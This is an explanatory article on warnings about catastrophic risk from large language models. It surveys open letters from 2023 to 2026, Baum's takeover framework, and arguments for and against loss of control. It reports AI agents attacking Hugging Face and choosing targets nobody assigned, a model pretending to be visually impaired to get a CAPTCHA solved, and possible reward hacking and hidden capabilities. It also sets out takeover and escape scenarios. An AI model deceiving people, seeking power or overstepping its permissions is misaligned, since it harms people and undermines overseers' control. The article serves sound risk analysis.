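# Warnings of catastrophe from AI chatbots: the arguments and the evidence

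## The systems and the warnings

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, AI researchers, economists, cybersecurity experts and eventually the heads of AI companies have warned that chatbots could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. These chatbots are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to converse. The warnings are based on two features of these systems. They learn from vast amounts of text that is not sorted by task, so nobody specifies in advance what they will be able to do. They also interact with people and other software, so the text they produce can have effects in the world.

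### How developers make a chatbot

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, remove duplicates and some of the rubbish, and cut the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the token that really came next is x_t, the network's loss on that step is

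loss = −log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. An algorithm calculates how each of the network's billions of adjustable numbers affected the loss, then shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens.

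A network that has learned some chemistry will predict the next line of a chemistry textbook better than one that has not, and the same is true of computer code, legal argument and small talk. Lowering the loss therefore tends to produce abilities, even though developers don't write down rules of grammar or chemistry and never have to list the abilities.

After pretraining, a network can continue text but doesn't reliably answer questions. If it is given a question, it may well produce four more, as if completing an exam paper. So developers train it on sample conversations that people have written, and then on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers adjust the LLM towards answers that the second model scores highly. More recently, developers have added a lot of training on problems with checkable solutions, such as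 a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. This training rewards the result, so a network can sometimes score well in a way its developers didn't intend.

An LLM can only output text, so developers let it use tools by connecting it to an ordinary program that detects text in an agreed format, such as a search query or a computer command. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, which the model uses to generate its next piece of text. If this loop runs for many steps towards a goal, with little or no human input between them, the system is called an agent. An agent may use exactly the same network as a chatbot, and the permissions set in the surrounding program determine what it can affect outside the conversation.

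### Why the two features matter

With most software, engineers decide what a program should do, write it, and test whether it does that. With an LLM, developers mostly train the network first and then test it to find out what it can do. The loss measures how well the network predicts text, not whether it can write a convincing fraudulent email in Hungarian or find a flaw in a web server. Developers have to test for such abilities separately, and they test only for those that occur to them. What models can do can also change greatly in a few years. Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that within four years, models went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Amodei runs one of those companies, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

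Developers now deliberately try to make systems good at programming and mathematics, so it is not entirely true that nobody specifies the systems' abilities. But aiming for a skill does not limit how it can be used, since finding a bug to repair it is much the same work as finding it to exploit it. Failure on a test is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool may bring it out later.

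Interaction matters because text does nothing until a person or a program acts on it. A program that executes commands does not hesitate as a human reader might, so connecting a model to tools changes the kind of harm at issue from bad advice to, for example, a break-in. Web pages and emails also enter the model's input as text, and an attacker can write them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he saw little sense in slowing down three years earlier because, he argues, the models of 2023 could not act as agents in any coherent way. He argues that studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria.

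The two features compound each other. Developers who cannot predict what a model will do must still decide what it can access. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) makes a similar point, saying that the actions a containment system permits have to be balanced against a "currently limited ability to predict" whether the model will cause a security failure. Its short-term remedy for models capable of cyberattacks is to disconnect them from the internet, which removes one route to harm without requiring a better understanding of the model.

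### The kinds of harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, but definitions differ widely on how large. California's 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Some forecasting surveys count only an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Existential risk is narrower still, covering only human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Experts who disagree about the chance of "catastrophe" may therefore be estimating the chances of different events.

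Harms also differ in how they come about. In misuse, a person wants to do damage and the AI system helps. In an accident, nobody wants the damage. The system makes a mistake or is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, but people can still step in. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct or stop the system. In the extreme case, a takeover catastrophe, AI systems gain control of the world and use it with catastrophic results. Economic disruption can happen even when nobody intends harm and the systems work as advertised, if employers everywhere adopt them at once.

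These distinctions matter because evidence for one warning may not support another. A record of criminals using chatbots supports a warning about misuse but provides very little evidence about takeover, and a fall in hiring supports neither warning.

The line between an accident and a loss of control is the hardest to draw. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses the term loss of control for any case in which people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts on its own. Because of the word "reliably", this could arguably include a system that people did stop, but late or by luck. The Panel found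 that halting the attack gives no assurance about more capable agents. It declined to predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty about whether one will happen as a sign that the systems will stay controllable.

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first of the famous letters on 22 March 2023. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause for at least six months the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They feared a flood of propaganda, the automation of jobs and, in time, a loss of control over civilisation to systems that not even their makers could understand or predict. The letter made headlines but, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause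 group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, had no effect on the industry's pace.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers explained in a preamble, reproduced in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter* (2023), that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might make this easier. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers alive, as well as Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The statement contains no call for any particular action, which probably helped people with very different plans to sign it.

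The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objected that this talk of future machines distracted from harm companies were already doing. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few firms.

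### From prohibition to pacing

The next statements proposed more specific remedies. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 a group of scientists warned that loss of human control or malicious use of AI "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity", and proposed that countries set up authorities to deal with AI incidents. A year later, some 200 experts and former heads of government called for international "red lines", rules that would forbid the most dangerous uses of AI and the most dangerous behaviour by AI, such as a system copying itself without human involvement. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* (2025) lists the dangers they named, including engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the manipulation of children.

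In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went well beyond its earlier request for a six-month pause. Its Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on AI that would outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The statement named the risks as economic upheaval, loss of control, threats to civil liberties and extinction. AI Safety Newsletter (2025) reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Even among the signers, there was some doubt about what the statement meant. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, The Decoder reported. Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* (2025) noted that Altman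 and Amodei did not sign this time. The same article revived the critics' 2023 complaint that chatbots far short of superintelligence were already pushing some users into mental health crises.

The warnings of 2026 came increasingly from inside the companies. On 28 July, a few days after a group of economists issued a statement, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) listed Amodei among them. By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026). It says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that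 capabilities could then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing everyone together.

As The Decoder observed, they asked for working brakes and did not yet ask anybody to slow down. That is a much weaker demand than a prohibition, which may explain why both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The attack on Hugging Face had come to light only a week earlier, and Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace themselves so that society has time to "harden" against new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google,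 warned of misuse instead. They said AI-enabled attacks would become far more common and sophisticated within months, and called for a worldwide effort on defence (Crellin, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, 2026).

### September 2026 and after

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* (2026) reports that he suggested a temporary ban on improving the models. It also reports that he told CNN, in a statement most retellings left out, that current models carry no risk of extinction and at worst might hack into something and do a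 lot of damage to infrastructure. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with him and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people in the laboratories believe, and much weaker evidence that they are right. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial motive to talk up the technology. But in an interview summarised in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* (2026), he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

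Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He warns of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He says he changed his mind about the speed of development because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had assigned. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposes that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do at once. He also proposes that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding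 with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026), quotes Altman agreeing and mentions that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The scientists' letter on AI and cybersecurity followed on 13 October. It had around 400 signatories from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (Reuters, 2026). By 19 October it had 499, according to *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. The scientists want dangerous models disconnected by default. They also want an international body to set standards for containing models that do need the internet, and to keep a register of containment failures that would eventually become public. They warn of worse damage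 to critical infrastructure and do not use the word "extinction" in their argument.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents reflect engineering failures more than any existential risk. The signatories partly agree, writing that one can read the incidents as a case for alignment research or as an irresponsible lapse in standard security practice, and they ask for work on both. LeCun and the signatories disagree mainly about whether better engineering will still be enough once the models are more capable, and past incidents can't settle that question.

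In November Amodei followed up with five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, the embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and holds that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's best practice woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

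Over three and a half years, the focus of the best-known warnings moved from machines that did not exist towards events that had happened. The harm the signatories can document is much smaller than the harm many of them fear.

### Three questions for any piece of evidence

A headline may call a model dangerous for answering exam questions about viruses, breaking into a practice server or breaking into a real company, but these are different findings. It also matters whether the researchers asked for the behaviour. A capability test shows what a model can do on request, and a propensity test shows what it tends to do when it has a choice.

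If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, the result means little until someone checks what the user could have found with a search engine in the same amount of time. The difference is called uplift, and it can be zero. Similarly, a count of AI-assisted frauds should be compared with a count of frauds committed without AI.

Amodei's botnet forecast starts from an observation that agents attacked targets nobody had given them, but four untested steps lie between that observation and the catastrophe. Later agents must become much more capable within a year, the misalignment must survive companies' efforts to remove it, the agents must escape from wherever they run, and defenders, who will have AI of their own, must fail to clear the infected machines. If each step had an even chance and the steps were independent, the probability of all four would be about 6 per cent. But an agent capable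 enough for one step is more likely to manage the next, so the true probability could be a good deal higher. The forecast ends at hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and extinction would take further steps.

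## The theoretical argument that language models could take control

Amodei's botnet forecast is about a single event in the coming year. The argument behind it is older than chatbots and applies to any AI system that becomes better than people at getting things done. Nobody can safely test the argument by experiment, so people have to rely heavily on theory to assess it. According to *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), people should not test the hypothesis that AI might cause human extinction unless they are already confident that it is false. Gathering even indirect evidence typically requires building powerful AI, which adds to any risk.

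### Four premises

1. Training can produce systems that outperform people at planning and acting in the world.
2. The goals of such a system are a by-product of its training, so they may differ from what its developers intended.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference, so the system has a reason to gather resources and to prevent people from stopping it.
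4. People could then fail to stop it.

If all four hold, the system could take control of the world. Whether that ends in catastrophe depends on what it does next.

The premise about ability goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He argued in 1965 that a system able to improve its own intelligence would get better at making further improvements, and could quickly become far more intelligent than people (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025). The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about such a system in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* requires less ability. He considers systems that make and follow plans, understand their strategic situation, and beat the best people at some of the skills that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion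 or business. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) holds that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without ever reaching human-level intelligence. The premise fails if the methods behind today's models stop producing improvements well before models have the abilities needed.

Older writers on AI goals started from the difficulty of saying what we want. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Developers of LLMs have a different problem because they don't write down a goal. They reward certain outputs, and many different goals could lead a network to produce the same outputs during training. Richard Ngo and his co-authors applied this argument to modern neural networks. They argued that a network that learns to please the people rating it might behave well under supervision and pursue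 something else when it has the chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compare training to natural selection, which favoured a taste for energy-rich food in humans, who now also buy sweeteners with no calories.

But an unintended goal may still be close enough to the intended one to be safe. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* argues that AI systems trained to imitate people probably do not pose an existential risk, and notes that none of the contrary arguments it examines had gone through peer review. Its argument is more reassuring about pretraining than about the later training on checkable problems, which rewards a result however the network reaches it.

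Steve Omohundro set out the premise about resources in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom later named it instrumental convergence. A system that no longer runs can't achieve anything, so staying in operation is useful for nearly every goal. Acquiring resources, becoming more capable and keeping its goals unchanged are useful to a system for the same range of goals. It doesn't need a survival instinct or any dislike of people to pursue them.

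This argument shows what would be useful to a system, but not what the system will do. A chatbot that only aims to translate a menu would gain little from a second data centre. For the argument to apply, a system must have goals that extend far beyond its current task and must put them above the limits people have set. Seizing power is also risky, so a system with modest goals might do better by cooperating. Researchers have since run experiments to see whether models tend to seek power or cooperate.

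The last premise is that an AI system could overcome human efforts to control it. Swoboda and colleagues give the usual reasoning, that a system far better than people at planning and persuasion would anticipate and counter those efforts. However, people start out in control of the power stations, hardware and armies, and will have other AI systems to help them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term autonomous planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

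### Baum's framework

Most writing on takeover dealt with hypothetical machines, but Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute examined actual LLMs. His paper *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024) listed characteristics that an AI system might need to take over and compared them with what researchers had observed in LLMs.

Baum considered two kinds of scenario. In a rapid single-system takeover, one AI system quickly gains enormous capabilities, suppresses its rivals and conquers the world by itself. In his example, an LLM seeks ever more computing power for choosing its next token and turns the planet into a factory for that purpose, killing everyone as a side effect. In a gradual multi-system takeover, companies use LLMs to automate one job after another, including the management of industrial, military and infrastructure systems, and for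 a while everybody profits. Eventually people can't remove the automation without severe disruption. They lose oversight of the LLMs, whose behaviour becomes erratic, and in the end lose access to what they need to survive. Economists have studied milder versions of this gradual loss of power.

Baum offers both as illustrations and does not predict either. He compares LLMs with seven characteristics:

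| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| C1: intelligence amplification | The system can increase its own abilities, for example by obtaining computing power, copying itself or changing its code |
| C2: strategizing | It can plan towards distant goals in a complex environment with intelligent opponents |
| C3: social manipulation | It can get people and institutions to help it, whether or not they realise that they are helping |
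| C4: hacking | It can find and exploit security flaws to pursue its goals despite human opposition |
| C5: technology research | It can lead the development of technologies that give it power over people |
| C6: economic productivity | It can earn money, or run so much of the economy that human workers become unnecessary |
| C7: dangerous goals | It pursues goals that would lead it to take over and to cause a catastrophe, deliberately or as a by-product |

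The first six come from Bostrom, who proposed them for the rapid scenario. Baum warns that the list may be neither necessary nor sufficient, though he finds it hard to imagine a takeover without strategizing. He combines the seven in a deliberately simple formula:

R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk that a particular AI system, or group of systems, causes a takeover catastrophe. P_T, which depends on the six capabilities, is the probability that it is able to take over. P_K, which depends on its goals, is the probability that it does take over, with catastrophic results, if it is able to.

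Baum gives no values, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a system has a 2 per cent chance of being able to take over, and a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it has that ability. Then

R = 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006

or 0.6 per cent. That is for one system. If companies built ten such systems and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.994^10, or about 5.8 per cent. Developers can lower R through either factor. Cutting a model off from the internet reduces P_T, and training that gives it safer goals reduces P_K.

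Multiplying six scores together doesn't fully capture P_T, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A system that is good at manipulating people can make up for weaker hacking by tricking an employee into revealing a password, and income from one activity can pay for another. The formula also fits the rapid scenario better than the gradual one. If people hand over the economy piece by piece, there may be no single day when the AI systems become able to take over, and P_T depends as much on what people choose to delegate as on what the models can do.

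### Baum's verdicts on the models of 2024

Baum assessed models of GPT-4's generation, so his conclusions are now out of date. He found some sign of all six capabilities, but most fell far short of what a takeover might require.

The gap was clearest in strategizing. In one test Baum cited, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. Even with a hint about the grammar, it offered "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". Models also failed at other planning tasks. They sometimes wrote that they wanted to avoid shutdown or acquire resources, but Baum cautioned that they might be reproducing patterns in their training text.

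Researchers had produced proofs of principle for intelligence amplification. One group used an LLM to generate answers to maths and science questions, then improved the model by training it on them. Another group had LLMs write a million programming problems with solutions, with a similar benefit for coding. Baum thought these methods were too narrow to matter for takeover, and observed that large industry investments were driving progress. He said he would be much more concerned if existing LLMs were doing most of the cutting-edge research on LLMs.

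He took a similar view of hacking. Models could help people test systems for weaknesses or steal credentials, but a takeover would require models to carry out operations on their own and for their own purposes. In technology research, too, models assisted human scientists, and not always well. Meta withdrew its scientific model Galactica after three days because it produced false science.

LLMs seemed more capable of social manipulation and economic productivity. In a game in which one player secretly kills the others, more advanced models were better at avoiding being caught. In a much-quoted test, an LLM claimed to be a person with impaired vision so that a human worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Baum pointed out that games are far simpler than real social life, and that models often made things up. Studies had found that LLMs made workers more productive, especially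 less skilled ones. But this didn't show that LLMs could run a whole economy, and the companies that sold them were losing a lot of money.

Baum is less reassuring about dangerous goals. If an LLM's goal is to choose the best token, more computing power would help, and the task doesn't require people. He notes that some researchers deny that LLMs have goals in the ordinary sense. Also, the fact that training selects networks for predicting tokens doesn't show that a network has that goal, and premise 2 is a reason to doubt that it does. Baum argues that a system is unlikely to be able to take over but have no idea of doing so. LLMs may have no real grasp of the outside world and so never think of seizing control of it, but then they probably couldn't seize it either. A model that did understand the world might have dangerous goals.

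Baum concluded that the LLMs of 2024 had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He gave three reasons for not setting it at zero. Models might have undiscovered capabilities, though this seemed unlikely because so many people were examining them. Researchers might be wrong about which capabilities a takeover requires. And models might be hiding their capabilities so that people would believe them safe. This last possibility applies to any AI system, and a poor test result can't rule it out. It justifies some humility, but if it were given much weight, no evidence of weakness could reassure anyone.

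Baum thought shortages of training text and computing power might slow the progress of future models, while synthetic data and better algorithms might speed it up. He sketched the risk by hand, as a curve that rises with model size and may level off, to emphasise how little anyone knows about its shape. He guessed that the risk would remain low because deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, seemed to have fundamental limits. He also thought the danger might come mainly from larger systems that use an LLM as one component and rely on other components for planning.

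Some of this is now out of date. Later models plan and hack much better than GPT-4 did, Amodei says AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose targets nobody had given them. None of this amounts to a takeover, but Baum advised governments to watch for increases in the seven characteristics and, if they saw any, to consider stronger measures, up to halting research until the danger is resolved. His 2024 case for restraint therefore needs a fresh assessment before it can be applied to 2026.

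### Do language models only reproduce patterns?

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". They argued that a model strings words together according to how they combined in its training text, without reference to meaning. The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a related point about understanding. Yann LeCun has written that "scaling is not enough", meaning that bigger models of the same kind won't reach human-level intelligence.

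If they are right, the premise about ability is doubtful. A system that only recombines what people have written should struggle in situations nobody has written about, and a takeover would certainly be one. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* (2025) argued similarly that many AI researchers do not expect predicting the next word to lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the range of tasks people can. It also said that LLMs no longer showed the exponential improvement of 2022 and 2023, but the following year's models made that claim out of date.

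The usual reply is that predicting text well requires more than parroting. Working out the answer helps a model predict the last line of a proof or the output of a program. But the takeover argument can leave open whether models understand anything, because it requires them to be competent, and a chess program can beat a grandmaster without knowing what a game is. The relevant competence is performing well on problems that are really new, which tests can measure without settling the question of understanding.

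The objection is stronger against the premise about goals. A model may plead not to be switched off because its training text contains many stories about robots that do. In that case, the plea would be poor evidence of a survival instinct. This explanation is fairly comforting if the model can only chat, but less so if it can run commands, because a model imitating a rogue robot can then do real damage.

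LeCun's objection is more specific, and better models of the present kind could prove it wrong. Baum noted that a 2021 study had found experts divided over whether deep learning could handle every type of intelligence. He thought both views deserved some weight.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

If abilities grow smoothly, people have time to notice a dangerous one coming. In 2022 Jason Wei and his co-authors reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly. On some tasks, models scored at about the level of chance until they reached a certain size, and then their scores rose sharply. Wei's team called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

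Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the tests. Many tests give credit only when the entire answer is correct. If an answer has 20 steps, and a model gets each one right with independent probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p^20. That chance is about 1 per cent when p is 0.8, 12 per cent at 0.9, 36 per cent at 0.95 and 82 per cent at 0.99, so steady improvement in the underlying skill looks like a leap in the score. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic tests to give partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps mostly became smooth curves.

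This is a good explanation of many of the jumps, but it is only partly reassuring, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. A break-in that requires 20 steps fails if any one of them fails, so the strict score is the relevant one for the defender. A smooth measure also gives a warning only if somebody chose it beforehand and knew what level would be dangerous. Baum thinks the surprises are a problem for governance whichever side is right, because people can't foresee how a new, larger model will affect society.

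### Does capability bring power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will keep improving but doubt that better models would quickly gain power over the world. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), their paper, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it resembles a separate species. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent.

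Their central claim is that a long chain of causes separates a new capability from its effects. In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals begin to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage limits how fast change can happen. Electrifying factories, for example, required changes to organisations and business models. Narayanan cites figures suggesting that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He expects the transformation to take decades.

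Narayanan and Kapoor defended their view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI systems that improve their own design would still face limits such as slow adoption, because many of these limits lie outside the systems. They also think people can control AI without first working out how to give it the right goals, and that controlling it does not seem particularly hard.

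Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. He considers self-improvement one of the main points in dispute. The two sides also disagree about how far AI could surpass human ability. Alexander argues that there is no reason evolution would have made people the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that trained people with simple software are already close to the limit of what can be forecast. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform such people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Forecasting contests and randomised trials can test these predictions.

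*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. The essay concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035.

Slow diffusion is a strong reply to the gradual scenario, because if companies need decades to reorganise themselves around AI, people have decades to notice what they are giving up. It is a much weaker reply to the rapid scenario, because an agent that breaks into servers doesn't have to wait for a hospital to change its procedures or a legislature to pass a law, and only one laboratory has to run it. The reply to the rapid scenario therefore depends mostly on the claim that control is fairly easy, and the attack on Hugging Face counts against that claim somewhat. Narayanan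 and Kapoor could answer that a failure of poor containment does not show that good containment is hard. They acknowledge that their thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Would people step in?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three popular arguments against worrying about existential risk and found all three inadequate. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but the paper sets out each premise, so readers can judge the reasoning for themselves.

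The checkpoints argument applies directly to premise 4. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after people had passed up several chances to intervene. They would have to build it, give up control of the resources it depends on, let the economy become fully automated, give it access to weapons, and then fail to switch it off. Steven Pinker's version is the shortest, which is that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we should not build one.

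Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later checkpoints are of little use. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack its way to weapons and copy itself elsewhere before people tried to switch it off. This is persuasive if the system is as capable as they assume, but they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain, which nearly guarantees that it would win. People might well be able to switch off a system that is merely better than them at some things.

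Swoboda and colleagues take the checkpoint before a dangerous model is built more seriously. To use it, developers must recognise that the next model is dangerous, which is difficult because models can have surprising abilities. Competitors must also agree to hold back, and commercial pressure makes agreement difficult. No laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, when the economic benefits of generative AI were still limited, so Swoboda and colleagues doubt that laboratories would hold back when the stakes are highest.

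According to the argument from human frailty, AI becomes an existential risk only through human failings such as recklessness, bad judgement or malice. Its defenders conclude that, since we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, we need not devote many resources to takeover scenarios. Swoboda and colleagues object that researchers who each act responsibly might still produce something dangerous together. If defenders call that a human failing too, then every technological disaster comes from human failing, and the claim becomes uninformative. Finding out which failings matter most would also require studying the scenarios that defenders say we can neglect. Much of the practical advice is still sound, because careless developers need better procedures whatever one thinks about superintelligence.

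Bender, Gebru and others made the distraction argument in 2023. As reconstructed, it holds that talk of existential risk draws attention from present harms because it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, allows companies to focus discussion on the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the concern about existential risk. In 2024 California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what one would expect if the argument were right. They grant that there may be some trade-offs. Even if the argument were entirely correct, it would not make any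 of the four premises less likely to be true, because it is about how people should divide their attention.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Taking control is different from causing extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats extinction, the collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes. Extinction is the hardest of the three to bring about. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all people across the wide range of environments they live in.

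In May 2025, RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. The study did not cover whether AI would try. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes what they found in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

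Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people are too numerous and dispersed. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the species. But the RAND team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone, and that the main obstacle would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. The RAND report, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), says the team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

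Ordinary climate change would leave some regions habitable, but certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic produced every year, could make the planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

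In all three scenarios, the AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer says it would fail if it lacked any one of these. He considers it plausible that somebody could create a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. But he opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe.

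The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND had overlooked how much time an AI system could have. It argues that once people have lost control they will probably not regain it, so the system would have no need to hurry. RAND's hypothetical system has to kill people who are still organised, able to detect it and running the power stations it depends on, whereas a system that already controlled the world would have overcome most of those obstacles.

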